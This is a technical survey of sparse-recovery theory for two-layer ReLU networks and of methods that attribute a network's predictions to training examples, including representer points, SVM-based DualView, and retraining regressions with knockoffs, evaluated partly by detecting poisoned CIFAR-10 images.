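The simplest case is a planted linear function, y = Xw, and a network with a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the input to the output. Here B is X. If some neuron is active on every training example, its block is also X, and the left side of the condition equals 1. Such a neuron exists when all the examples lie on one side of some plane through the origin. For independent Gaussian inputs, this almost always happens when n < 2d and almost never when n > 2d, so recovery in the relaxed problem changes abruptly around n = 2d, whereas ordinary linear regression needs only n = d.

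Recovery fails less often in the exact problem. The duplicate neuron can replace the linear part only if the planted function is nonnegative on every training example, and Wang and colleagues' proof that recovery fails for n below 2d assumes this. For a direction chosen before the data, the condition holds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. When it does not hold, the planted function remains the unique solution for n between d and 2d.

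In simulations of the relaxed problem with d input variables, for d from 10 to 100, recovery began to succeed at between 2d and 3d examples. Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's outputs, needed about 4d examples to recover two planted neurons and 6d to recover three. The theory for two neurons covers only opposite or perpendicular weight vectors, in the limit of infinitely many examples. Noise also increases the number of examples the proofs require. The guarantee for a noisy linear function requires at least 1,024d examples, or about 3.1 million for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each.

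### Recovering input variables

Li, Wang and Ding (2023) study data generated by a network that depends on only a few of its p inputs in *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*. Among all networks with r neurons and a mean squared error of at most σ², their estimator is the one with the smallest sum of absolute input weights. They assume independent Gaussian inputs, output weights of ±1, and a data-generating network whose neurons have weight vectors that point in clearly different directions.

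If the planted network has s nonzero input weights, the theorem requires more than a constant times s³r¹³log⁴(p/δ) examples and a noise level σ below a constant divided by r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated weights are within a constant times σ of the planted ones, apart from the order of the neurons. Thresholding these estimates leaves exactly the relevant inputs if their true weights are large enough. The required number of examples grows only slowly with p, but doubling the number of neurons r multiplies it by 2¹³ = 8,192.

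The experiments needed far fewer examples than such a bound suggests. With 500 examples, 100 inputs and 16 planted neurons, the two-layer method found all 10 relevant inputs in noiseless data and added 0.75 irrelevant ones on average. At a noise level of 5, it found an average of 7.8 relevant inputs and added 12.3 irrelevant ones.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict the body mass index of 66 boys at age 18 from ten measurements. Their two-layer network selected weight and height at 18, which determine the index, in all 20 runs. It also selected height at age nine in 12 of them. The method selects measurements and does not rank the boys whose data trained the network.

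### Recovering sparse weights

The estimator of Li and colleagues is the global minimum of a non-convex problem, and ordinary training may not find it. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) proves that iterative hard thresholding recovers the planted weights. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared error, then sets all but the s̃ largest coefficients to zero. The paper applies this algorithm to a design matrix A = [D₁X, …, DₚX] with columns scaled to length 1.

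The theorem covers two-layer networks with a single output and Gaussian inputs. Every activation pattern must include at least a fixed share of the training examples, and any two patterns must differ on at least a share γ of them. The second requirement serves as an incoherence condition, because neurons active on nearly the same examples have nearly the same columns. Both requirements hold with high probability if, for example, the planted output weights are ±1 and each neuron has a suitable number of nonzero input weights.

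The algorithm must keep s̃ ≥ 32(β/α)²s coefficients, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients in the planted network, and α and β are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of AₛᵀAₛ for any set of 2s̃ + s columns. Because β ≥ α, each set has at least 65s columns. The paper's lower bound on α is 1 minus several terms, one of which is at least the number of columns divided by n^(1/4), where n is the number of examples. The bound is therefore positive only if n exceeds (65s)⁴, which is about 1.8 × 10¹¹ for ten nonzero weights.

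Again, the experimental results were much better than the proof guarantees. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci fitted planted networks with 100 inputs using 50,000 examples. They sampled activation patterns at random and updated them during training, because listing them all is impractical. For a network with 10 neurons and a budget of 500 nonzero weights, the fitted outputs matched the planted network's to numerical precision when they updated the patterns at least every four steps. When they kept the initial patterns, the typical error was about 10% of the largest output. These errors measure prediction, not recovery of the weights.

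A network with one neuron and one nonzero weight, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, reached 98.85% accuracy on test images. The nonzero weight identifies a single pixel that separates the two digits, but it does not show which training images led the network to use that pixel.

### Features built from training examples

Two results come closer to selecting training examples. Zeger, Wang and colleagues show in *A Library of Mirrors* that for one-dimensional inputs, training a two-layer ReLU network is equivalent to a lasso with an explicit list of features. Each training point xⱼ contributes two, the ramps (x − xⱼ)₊ and (xⱼ − x)₊. Equivalence means that the two problems have the same optimal value and a lasso solution gives the weights of an optimal network. The result holds for any responses and does not assume a planted network.

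A nonzero coefficient puts a kink in the fitted function at xⱼ. Its value is the change of slope there, or part of the change if the lasso selects both ramps. The coefficient is therefore tied to a training example, but it describes the shape of the whole function.

Suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with responses 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the penalty is so small that the network fits them exactly. Solving the lasso for the full data and for two reduced sets gives:

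| Training data | Fitted function | Selected points | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five points | 2 − (2 − x)₊ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Without the point at 2 | 2 − ½(1 − x)₊ − ½(3 − x)₊ | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Without the points at 0 and 1 | 2 | None | 2 |

The lasso selects only the point at 2, yet retraining without that point does not change the prediction at 0.5. Other networks are equally good after this removal, but they all predict 0.5 at that input. Removing the points at 0 and 1, which the lasso did not select, changes the prediction to 2. A network trained on the selected point alone predicts 2 everywhere, so that point is not sufficient for the original prediction either.

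The link to individual examples weakens with more layers. Zeger and colleagues extend the equivalence to three- and four-layer networks made of parallel chains with one neuron per layer. At four layers, a kink can also lie at the reflection of one training point about another, where there may be no training example.

*From Complexity to Clarity* (Pilanci, 2023) generalises the ramps to d-dimensional inputs, using geometric algebra to write the features as ratios of volumes. For neurons without a bias term (an added constant), each feature measures an input's distance from the flat surface through the origin and d − 1 training samples, and is zero for inputs on one side of that surface. The lasso then selects among all possible groups of d − 1 samples.

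This form is exact when the training penalty uses sums of absolute weights instead of squares and the coordinate directions count as extra samples. For ordinary weight decay it is approximate, and the best network of this form has a training objective at most 1/(1 − ε) times the optimum, where ε is small if the samples point in sufficiently varied directions. For Gaussian data, Pilanci's bound on the number of samples needed grows as d/ε⁴.

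A nonzero coefficient in this lasso means that the network has a neuron whose boundary passes through the chosen samples, so the neuron outputs zero on them. In two dimensions, for example, the sample (0, 1) produces the feature (x₁)₊, which is 0 for that sample and 1 for the input (1, 0), even though the input is perpendicular to the sample. The samples that define a feature with a large coefficient are therefore not prototypes that the input resembles. The coefficient also applies to the group of samples as a whole and does not weight them individually.

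The groups are small only when the data have few dimensions. If CIFAR-10 images span all 3,072 dimensions, each first-layer neuron of a fully connected network needs 3,071 samples. The computation needed to solve the lasso exactly also grows exponentially with the dimension, so Pilanci proposes a shortcut called polishing. It takes a trained neuron, finds the samples on which its output before the ReLU is closest to zero, and replaces the neuron with one that is exactly zero on them. It then refits the later weights.

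Polishing improved the accuracy of a four-layer convolutional network that distinguishes aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, though some of the gain may come from the refitting. First-layer neurons in such a network take small image patches as input, so the samples that define them are patches rather than whole training images.

### What deployed networks lack

The recovery theorems for neurons, inputs and weights cover two-layer networks. Pilanci describes optimal weights in deeper networks, but the later features are built from the previous layer's activations on the training samples, and those activations depend on all the earlier neurons. The theorems' sample thresholds also rely mainly on random, typically Gaussian inputs, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

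The theorems also assume that a small network generated the responses, apart from limited noise. Without such a network, there is no true support to recover. The lasso forms of Zeger and colleagues and of Pilanci do not need this assumption. They establish which features an optimal network can use, but they do not guarantee that the selection is unique or correct.

Most of these results describe global optima, which ordinary training may not reach. Iterative hard thresholding avoids this problem only by listing every activation pattern in advance. With 100 inputs, 50,000 examples and five nonzero weights per neuron, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci's upper bound on the number of patterns exceeds 10³⁰.

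Ordinary training sometimes produces results close to what the theory predicts. Zeger and colleagues report small networks, trained with the standard optimiser Adam, that have the predicted features. Wang and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, to train networks with a skip connection on responses from a planted linear function. The test error roughly followed the predicted pattern, but the distance between the learned linear part and the planted one showed no clear transition. They note that such training can stop at a local minimum.

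## Rebuilding a trained network's output from a few training examples

Reconstruction regressions work for networks of any depth because they leave every layer before the last unchanged. They start from an identity that Yeh, Kim and colleagues proved in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

### The representer decomposition

Let f(x) be the vector of m features that enters the last layer, and let w be the last-layer weights for one class. The network's score for that class, or logit, is wᵀf(x). A softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. The N training examples have feature vectors f₁, …, f_N.

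Suppose training minimises the average loss plus γ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights, and has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The decomposition then takes three steps.

1. The gradient with respect to w is (1/N)Σgᵢfᵢ + 2γw, where gᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its own score for the class.
2. Setting this to zero gives w = Σaᵢfᵢ, with weights aᵢ = −gᵢ/(2γN).
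3. Multiplying both sides by f(x) gives the score as a weighted sum of similarities:

wᵀf(x) = Σ aᵢ·fᵢᵀf(x)

The aᵢ are the representer weights. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive weights excitatory and those with negative weights inhibitory. In one case, a network mislabelled 12 of 181 test photographs of antelopes as deer, and the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Those images showed antelopes beside larger animals, such as elephants and zebras, and carried the larger animal's label.

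The identity is exact only at a stationary point. If the gradient is a small nonzero vector v, the sum differs from the score by vᵀf(x)/(2γ). With γ = 0.001, this error is 500 vᵀf(x). Yeh and colleagues therefore finish training the last layer with a more precise optimiser.

If a network was trained by someone else, perhaps without the penalty, its last layer can be refitted to the network's own output probabilities. On CIFAR-10, refitting took less than a minute, and the new probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals on both training and test images.

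That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Suppose half of a network's outputs lie around 0.05 and half around 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. A surrogate that gets each output's group right but picks a random value within it, with the same spread, has a Pearson correlation of about 0.99 with the network. Its Kendall rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of outputs, is only about 0.5. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses Kendall's measure for this reason. It also rejects test accuracy as a measure of faithfulness, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

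### From dense weights to a lasso

With the usual cross-entropy loss, gᵢ is pᵢ − 1 if example i belongs to the class and pᵢ otherwise, where pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to the class on that example. The weights are therefore (1 − pᵢ)/(2γN) for examples in the class and −pᵢ/(2γN) for the rest. A softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so every training example has a nonzero weight for every class.

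With 50,000 examples and γ = 0.001, the denominator 2γN is 100. A training image of a ship that the network labels correctly with probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.0001 for the ship class, and one with probability 0.6 has a weight of 0.004. The largest weights belong to the examples that the network fits worst. When a layer is refitted to a given network, the weight is instead the given network's probability minus the refitted layer's, divided by 2γN. An example then has a large weight because the refitted layer fails to match the network on it, which is a questionable reason to present it as an explanation.

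A short list requires a penalty on the number or size of the weights. Let F hold the features of the training examples as rows, and H the features of the inputs on which the reconstruction should match the network. The network's scores on those inputs are Hw, and the lasso version of the reconstruction regression minimises

½‖Hw − HFᵀa‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The design matrix HFᵀ has 50,000 columns for CIFAR-10 and one row per input. Each row is a linear combination of the m columns of F, so the matrix has rank at most m. Once m inputs have given linearly independent rows, further inputs add no information about w. If m is 512, the regression has the equivalent of at most 512 measurements, however many inputs it uses.

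### Many sets rebuild the same output

If the training features span all m dimensions, any m linearly independent feature vectors from the training set form a basis, so some weighted sum of them equals w exactly. The corresponding m examples then reproduce the score on every possible input. The same examples reproduce the scores for all classes if each class has its own set of weights.

For example, suppose training examples A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and w is (2, 1).

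| Examples used | Weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| B and C | −1 and 2 | 3 |

All three pairs give the same score on every input. B is excitatory in the first pair, absent from the second and inhibitory in the third, so even the sign of an example's weight depends on which other examples are used with it.

With m = 512 and 50,000 examples in general position (every 512 of them linearly independent), about 10¹²³⁸ sets of 512 examples rebuild the scores perfectly. Support recovery assumes one true support, but the network's outputs give no way to tell these sets apart.

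A smaller exact set would be a better candidate. If the examples are in general position and 256 or fewer of them rebuild a score exactly, no other set that small can do so. But the weight vectors that 511 or fewer examples can rebuild lie on a finite number of flat surfaces with zero total volume in the 512-dimensional space. A trained w lies on one of these surfaces only if something about the training causes it to.

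The lasso still returns an answer, which approaches the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute weights as λ shrinks towards zero. In the table, that reconstruction uses A and C. This criterion favours examples with long feature vectors, because they need smaller weights. It never selects an example whose feature vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other examples' feature vectors and their negatives, since a combination of those could replace it with a smaller sum of absolute weights. The lasso therefore tends to select extreme examples over typical ones unless the feature vectors are first scaled to equal length.

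### How small a set the theorems cover

The lasso theorems could still apply to a network whose scores can be reconstructed exactly from a few training examples. A guarantee based on mutual coherence doesn't require knowing which examples the reconstruction uses, but 50,000 columns in 512 dimensions cannot all be nearly orthogonal, and the Welch bound limits how close to orthogonal they can get.

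1. Scale every column to length 1 and put all the cosines in an N × N matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to N.
2. The columns lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. Their squares add up to at least N²/m, the value they would have if all m were equal.
3. The same total equals the sum of the squared cosines, which is at most N + N(N − 1)μ² when the coherence is μ.
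4. Combining the two gives

μ ≥ √((N − m)/(m(N − 1)))

For N = 50,000 and m = 512, the coherence is at least 0.044. The guarantee requires μ < 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.048 for 11 relevant examples and 0.043 for 12, so it covers at most 11 examples even with the best possible feature geometry. Collecting more images makes almost no difference, because the lower bound on coherence is already close to its limit of 1/√m. Quadrupling the layer's width to 2,048 features, as in the last hidden layer of the common ResNet-50 network, raises the maximum only to 23 examples.

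Wainwright's threshold for random designs allows more relevant examples. If the features were independent Gaussian numbers and the regression fitted w directly, 512 measurements would be enough for about 23 relevant examples in the absence of noise. A network's outputs contain no measurement noise, but if no short list of examples reproduces w exactly, the part of w that the list misses acts as noise. The theorems assume that noise is independent of the columns, but this error is made up of the columns that the list leaves out.

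### Changing the number of dimensions

Engel and colleagues use a different measure of similarity, which changes m. They compare examples by the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to all its parameters, not only by their last-layer features. Two inputs are then similar if a small change to the parameters would move their outputs in similar ways. This measure approximates the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool in deep learning theory. Their surrogate is a weighted sum of these similarities plus a constant, with one weight per training example and class. The surrogates' outputs correlated consistently with those of the original networks, which included an image classifier and a language model.

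A network usually has many more parameters than training examples, so the 50,000 columns can be linearly independent. If they are, the weights that reproduce the network's scores on all the training images are unique and in general all nonzero, so an exact match needs all 50,000 columns. To save memory, Engel and colleagues can compress the gradients to 10,240 random combinations. If the similarity uses a single compressed gradient per example, as in one of their versions, the Welch bound is 0.0088, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 57 examples.

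Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, move in the opposite direction. They extend the decomposition to linear models with an L1 penalty on the model's parameters. The optimality condition for such a model is (1/N)Σgᵢxᵢ + γs = 0, where s holds the signs of the nonzero parameters and numbers between −1 and 1 elsewhere. Multiplying each coordinate by the absolute value of its parameter turns s into w, which gives

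w = Σ (−gᵢ/(γN))·(|w| ⊙ xᵢ)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Two examples now count as similar only through inputs with nonzero parameters, and inputs with larger parameters count for more.

The penalty makes the model's parameters sparse, but not the weights on the training examples. Each weight is still a derivative of the loss, which is never zero for cross-entropy. If 50 parameters are nonzero, 50 suitable examples rebuild the output exactly. But the sparse-recovery guarantee covers at most four examples, because 50,000 columns in 50 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.141.

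Tsai and colleagues prove a similar result for the nuclear norm, a penalty that makes a matrix of parameters low-rank and is common in recommender systems. In that case even the similarity is not unique, because the proof allows two versions, one based on the matrix's rows and one on its columns. Tsai and colleagues suggest averaging the two.

### Near-duplicates and neural collapse

Real features are far from optimally arranged for sparse recovery. If even one pair of training images has features with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the coherence guarantee holds only for k = 1.

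The irrepresentable condition can still hold when columns are this similar, but only by a small margin. If five relevant examples have coefficients of the same sign and every pair of columns has a cosine of 0.9, the margin is 0.022, and the penalty in Wainwright's theorem would have to be about 46 times as large as for orthogonal columns.

When a classifier keeps training long after it fits its training set, the features of each class tend to draw together around their mean, and the class means tend to spread out evenly. This is called neural collapse. In the limit, all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of ships would have the same features, and there would be only ten distinct columns among the 50,000, which hold one training image each.

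One image from each class would then rebuild every score exactly. There are 5,000¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, ways to choose the ten images, and they all work equally well. A method could therefore match the network perfectly with ten images, even though its choice among the 5,000 ship images was arbitrary.

If the features were not clustered but pointed, like w, in random directions in 512 dimensions, even the best ten of 50,000 images would account for only about a third of a score's variance. So a very short list of images can reproduce the network's output well when the features are clustered, which is also when the choice of images matters least. Collapse is usually partial, so most real networks fall between these two cases.

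To test whether the particular images matter for a given network, one can replace each selected image with another of the same class that has similar features, refit the weights, and check how much the reconstruction's agreement with the network changes. If it hardly changes, the selected images show what kinds of image the network relies on, but the individual images have no special role.

### Training a network to be explained by few examples

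Iwata and Yoshikawa tested directly how well short lists of training examples match a network's output. Their datasets were small: 214 samples of glass described by their chemical content, 946 silhouettes of vehicles, 2,310 sets of image measurements, and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A pretrained network had converted each CIFAR-10 image into 1,000 numbers. They used 70% of each dataset for training, so the largest training set had about 1,600 examples and the CIFAR-10 one had 700. The networks had four layers, with 512 units per hidden layer for CIFAR-10 and 64 for the others.

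The method gives each weight a gate instead of using an L1 penalty. The weight is the product of a size and a gate value between 0 and 1. During training, the gate value is a learned number plus Gaussian noise, cut off at 0 and 1. The penalty is the sum over all gates of the probability that the gate is above 0, so it discourages using an example but not giving it a large weight. This avoids the shrinkage that causes the lasso's false selections. But the problem is no longer convex, so training may stop at a poor selection, and the lasso's recovery theorems do not apply.

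The main comparison was between two ways of fitting the explanation. One trains the network as usual, freezes it, and then fits the explanation's weights. The other trains the network and the explanation together, minimising the network's error on the labels, the mismatch between network and explanation, and the gate penalty. Because the network and the explanation share features, joint training can change those features to make the network easier to explain.

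| Approach | Accuracy of the network's predictions | Top-class agreement with a short list |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation fitted after training | High | Low |
| Joint training with gates | Comparable | High |
| Predictions made by the short list itself | Low | Perfect by construction |

Gates improved agreement for already-trained networks, but it remained low. With ten examples, giving the mismatch term more weight generally raised agreement and lowered accuracy.

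If ten examples cannot reliably reproduce even the top class of a network already in use, they can hardly explain its scores. Joint training does not solve this problem, because it produces a different network, and the short list then explains the new one. However, the evidence is limited to small networks and datasets. Iwata and Yoshikawa also shortened the lists by keeping the top-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero. Refitting the remaining weights might have raised the agreement of the lists fitted after training.

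On CIFAR-10, joint training with gates selected a representative image for each class, as expected under neural collapse. Joint training can reduce the mismatch by drawing the features of each class together, so part of the improvement may come from making the images of a class interchangeable. The experiments did not test whether other images of the same classes would have worked as well.

### When margin-based training gives real sparsity

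The representer weights are dense because the cross-entropy loss always has a nonzero derivative. A loss that is flat for well-classified examples gives them weights of exactly zero. One such loss is the hinge loss used in support vector machines (SVMs), which is zero once the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by at least 1. The examples with nonzero weights, called support vectors, lie on this margin or violate it.

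*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain trained networks. It keeps the network's features and replaces the last layer with a multiclass SVM. An expanded 2025 version of the paper calls this method DualDA. Each training example's contribution to a score is again a weight times a similarity. A parameter C sets the penalty for violating the margin, and a higher C leaves fewer support vectors. With C = 0.1 on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the top 0.1% of training examples accounted for the entire attribution.

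The SVM learns from the training labels, not from the network's outputs, so it may not agree with the network. Yolcu and colleagues compared the two models' last-layer weights, scores and predicted classes, and found high similarity on all three of their datasets, about as high as for the dense representer weights.

They also set the smallest representer weights to zero, leaving the same number of examples. On AwA2 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, the similarity to the network dropped sharply even at the mildest level of sparsity, while on CIFAR-10 it dropped less. They conclude that sparsity has to come from the fitting method, not from trimming afterwards. The experiment is good evidence against trimming, but it does not show that the trimmed sets could not match the network, because the remaining weights were not refitted.

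The expected number of support vectors depends mainly on the number of dimensions, m. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) cites an estimate by Buhot and Gordon for two classes that a plane can separate, with Gaussian features that vary equally in all directions. When there are far more examples than dimensions, about 0.952m examples are support vectors. For m = 512, that is 487 examples, or about 1% of 50,000 examples.

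The SVM's 487 support vectors are a sparse set, but only slightly smaller than the 512 examples that can rebuild any score. They are also far too many for the coherence guarantee or Wainwright's threshold to support recovery, so a lasso fitted to the SVM's scores might select quite different examples. The SVM's own optimality conditions identify its support vectors without those theorems. Clustered features can reduce the number of support vectors, but they also make similar examples easier to swap for one another.

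The sparsity disappears in high dimensions. According to later work that Hsu and colleagues describe, every example becomes a support vector once the number of Gaussian dimensions reaches about 2N log N. With 512 features, this happens at around 60 training examples, so an SVM fitted to a small fine-tuning set may select every example. For 50,000 examples, it takes about 1.1 million dimensions. A large network's gradient features have more dimensions than that, but their variance is usually concentrated in fewer directions. Hsu and colleagues show that this effective number of dimensions is what matters.

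Errors and ambiguous labels also add support vectors. Every misclassified training example violates the margin, so an SVM that misclassifies 5% of its 50,000 training examples has at least 2,500 support vectors.

Ordinary training can come close to the same sparsity. Yolcu and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain networks that separate their training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges towards a maximum-margin solution. With two classes, the representer weight of a well-classified example shrinks roughly as e^(−t), where t is the gap between its two scores. An example with a gap of 15 therefore has about 1/150 of the weight of one with a gap of 10, while for gaps of 1.5 and 1 the ratio is about 2/3. Sparsity among the examples thus requires features that separate the classes, many more examples than effective dimensions, few label errors, and either a hinge loss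 or scores large enough to approximate its effect.

Unlike the other reconstructing sets, the support vectors are sufficient for retraining the last layer, because refitting the SVM on them alone gives the same weights. This holds only if the features are frozen, and the discarded examples may have helped to shape those features.

A sparse set of support vectors can also leave out most of the training examples that produced a behaviour. Yolcu and colleagues added a visual mark to some training images of one class, so the network learned to predict that class whenever the mark appeared. They checked whether the attributions identified the marked training images. On MNIST, DualDA failed this test with C between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ and passed it perfectly with C = 10⁻⁹, where many more examples have nonzero weights.

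## Measuring each example's effect by retraining on random subsets

In a reconstruction regression, the trained network determines the columns, so similar images have similar columns. A retraining regression avoids this problem because the experimenter draws the columns at random. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and a paper by Ilyas and colleagues from the same year developed this approach, using image classifiers that are small by today's standards. The procedure has four steps.

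1. Draw M random subsets of the N training examples.
2. Train a network on each subset.
3. Record each network's output on the photograph in question.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts the M outputs from the membership matrix.

The second step, training the networks, takes nearly all of the computation, but the same networks work for any number of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used the outputs of a single pool of networks to fit 10,000 datamodels, one for each CIFAR-10 test image.

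### Designing the columns

Suppose there are 10,000 subsets, and each includes every training example independently with probability 1/2. If the columns hold 0s and 1s, each column has about 5,000 ones, and any two columns share about 2,500 of them. Their cosine is about 2,500/5,000 = 0.5. At that coherence, the 1/(2k − 1) limit allows only one relevant example.

This similarity arises only because both columns have an average of 1/2. Subtracting the average changes the entries to −1/2 and +1/2, and the expected cosine falls to zero. Including an intercept that the lasso does not penalise has the same effect as subtracting the average.

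An image's membership column is random and doesn't depend on the image's content. The columns for two copies of the same photograph agree in about half of the rows, as do the columns for a ship and a frog. The regression can therefore estimate a separate coefficient for each copy, although each may have little effect on its own if the other can replace it.

Some similarity between columns remains by chance. With 10,000 networks, the cosine between two centred columns is typically about 0.01 in absolute value, and the largest among the 1.25 billion pairs is about 0.06. The coherence guarantee then covers up to 8 relevant examples. With 300,000 networks, the largest cosine is about 0.011 and the guarantee covers about 45. Training more networks keeps raising this limit, whereas with 512 features the guarantee never covers more than 11 examples. The reasoning behind Wainwright's threshold for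 random designs also applies approximately, because an irrelevant membership column is independent of the relevant ones.

Ilyas and colleagues draw subsets of exactly half the training set, so the inclusions are not quite independent. Including one image makes each of the others slightly less likely to be included, so each pair of columns has a correlation of −1/(N − 1), or −0.00002. Every row also has the same number of ones, so the intercept can offset any constant added to all the coefficients. Among these equivalent solutions, the lasso's penalty favours those with many zeros.

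Random subsets therefore satisfy the condition on the columns. But the support-recovery theorems also assume a linear response, and a network's output may not be a sum of the separate effects of its training examples.

### The average marginal effect

Lin and colleagues define a quantity that the regression estimates even when the network's response is not linear. Let U(S) be the output after training on a subset S, for example the probability of the predicted class. The average marginal effect (AME) of an example is the expected value of

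U(S with the example) − U(S)

where S is a random subset of the other examples.

When each example is included with probability 1/2, the best linear fit gives this quantity. Let x be +1 for an included example and −1 for an excluded one, and let Y be the output.

1. The columns are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, so the linear fit with the smallest expected squared error gives each example the coefficient E[xY].
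2. Splitting this expectation by membership gives ½E[Y | included] − ½E[Y | excluded].
3. Inclusions are independent, so the other examples have the same distribution in both cases. The difference between the two expectations is therefore the AME, and the coefficient is half of it.

None of these steps requires Y to be linear in membership. In the four-group model, adding group 1 changes the outcome only if group 2 is absent and group 3 or 4 is present, which has probability ½ × ¾ = 3/8. This equals every group's coefficient in the linear regression, and it is the correct average effect even though the effect in any one subset is 0 or 1.

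The average depends on how large the subsets are. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the score they wanted to explain changed only among random subsets with between 10% and 50% of the training data. Because this range is unknown in advance, they draw a new inclusion probability p for every subset, usually from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and average the marginal effect over these values. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a player's contribution over teams of every size.

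Varying p makes the columns correlated again, because a subset with a high p includes most of the examples and one with a low p excludes most of them. With the four values above, ±1 columns have a correlation of 0.2. Lin and colleagues remove it by rescaling the entries:

- 1/(p√v) if the subset includes the example
- −1/((1 − p)√v) if it does not

Here v is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)). The entries now average zero at every p, so different columns are uncorrelated, and dividing the entries by √v gives them variance 1. By the same argument as before, the best linear coefficient is AME/√v. For the four values of p, v is about 5.2, so the coefficient is 0.44 times the AME.

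### An error bound and a cutoff

The best linear fit would require infinitely many networks. For a finite number, Lin and colleagues assume that only k examples have a nonzero AME and apply a known result about the lasso. If M is at least k(1 + log(N/k)), then for some penalty, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − AME/√v‖ ≤ C·√(k log N / M)

The constant C depends only on δ and the range of the column entries. The number of networks needed to bring the total error in the AMEs down to e is therefore proportional to k log N/e², which grows slowly with the size of the training set. The proof allows the part of the response that the linear fit misses to depend on the columns. Wainwright's theorem requires independent noise, which makes it harder to apply to a network whose examples interact.

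The bound limits the error of the coefficients, but it does not guarantee that the estimate identifies exactly which examples have nonzero effects. A thousand irrelevant examples with estimated effects of 0.001 each would add at most about 0.03 to the Euclidean error.

We can use the bound to choose a cutoff for selecting examples. If the total error is at most e, no single estimate can be wrong by more than e. Keeping only the examples whose estimated effect exceeds e in absolute value therefore leaves out every example with no effect, since its estimate is at most e, and keeps every example whose effect is larger than 2e, since its estimate is above e. Examples with smaller nonzero effects may be kept or left out, so the selection is guaranteed to equal the support only if every nonzero effect exceeds 2e.

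Meeting this requirement can take many trained networks. Shapley values add up to the difference between the output with all the data and the output with none, which is at most 1 for a probability. If 50 examples contribute equally to that total, each has an effect of at most 0.02, so e must be below 0.01. For k equal effects, e must be below 1/(2k), and the number of networks the bound requires grows as k³ log N instead of k log N. A direct bound on the largest single error could reduce that number.

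The proof also gives no numerical value for C and does not identify the right penalty. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and choose the penalty by cross-validation. So in practice we do not know e and cannot calculate the cutoff.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Lin and colleagues decide which coefficients to trust by using knockoffs, a statistical technique that adds a fake variable for every real one. For each training example, they draw a second membership column with the same inclusion probabilities but never use it to choose training data. The fake column cannot affect the networks, so any coefficient it receives is due to chance.

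They fit the lasso to the real and fake columns together and compute, for each example,

W = max(ŵ, 0) − max(ŵ′, 0)

where ŵ is the real coefficient and ŵ′ the fake one. If an example has no influence on the output, swapping its two columns changes nothing about their distribution, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of examples with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant examples have W at or above t. If 3 examples are below −t and 30 are above t, about 10% of those 30 are probably false discoveries.

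The method uses the smallest t at which this estimated share is at most a target q. The guarantee is that the expected value of

(false selections)/(all selections + 1/q)

is at most q. Knockoffs are often difficult to construct because they require the joint distribution of the columns. In a retraining experiment, the experimenter chose that distribution.

Lin and colleagues usually set q to 0, which selects only examples whose W is larger than the absolute value of the most negative W. The formal guarantee is empty in this case because 1/q is infinite, but the expected number of errors is still limited. The selection is equivalent to going through the examples from the largest |W| downwards and stopping at the first negative W. Each irrelevant example is equally likely to have a positive or negative W, so the expected number of irrelevant examples selected before stopping is at most 1,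 like the number of heads before the first tail in a series of coin flips.

For this argument, an example is irrelevant only if including it in the subset has no effect on the output once p and the choice of all other examples are fixed. An example that helps in some subsets and hurts equally in others is therefore relevant, even though its AME is zero.

### Finding poisoned examples

Lin and colleagues poisoned training data so that they would know which examples were responsible for certain predictions, since ordinary training sets don't include this information. In one CIFAR-10 test, they added a small red square to 50 of the 50,000 training images so that the network would give test images with the square a label they chose. They then looked for the training examples that caused a given wrong label, and counted a selected example as correct if it was poisoned.

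The reported number of networks is c·k·log₂N, with a different c for each test. For the CIFAR-10 test with 50 poisoned images and c = 16, this is 16 × 50 × 15.61, or about 12,500 networks. The table applies the same formula to all the main tests. Precision is the share of selected examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method selected.

| Test | Poisoned/candidates | Training | Networks | Precision | Recall |
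|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisons | 50/50,000 | From scratch | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 poisons | 20/49,970 | From scratch | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
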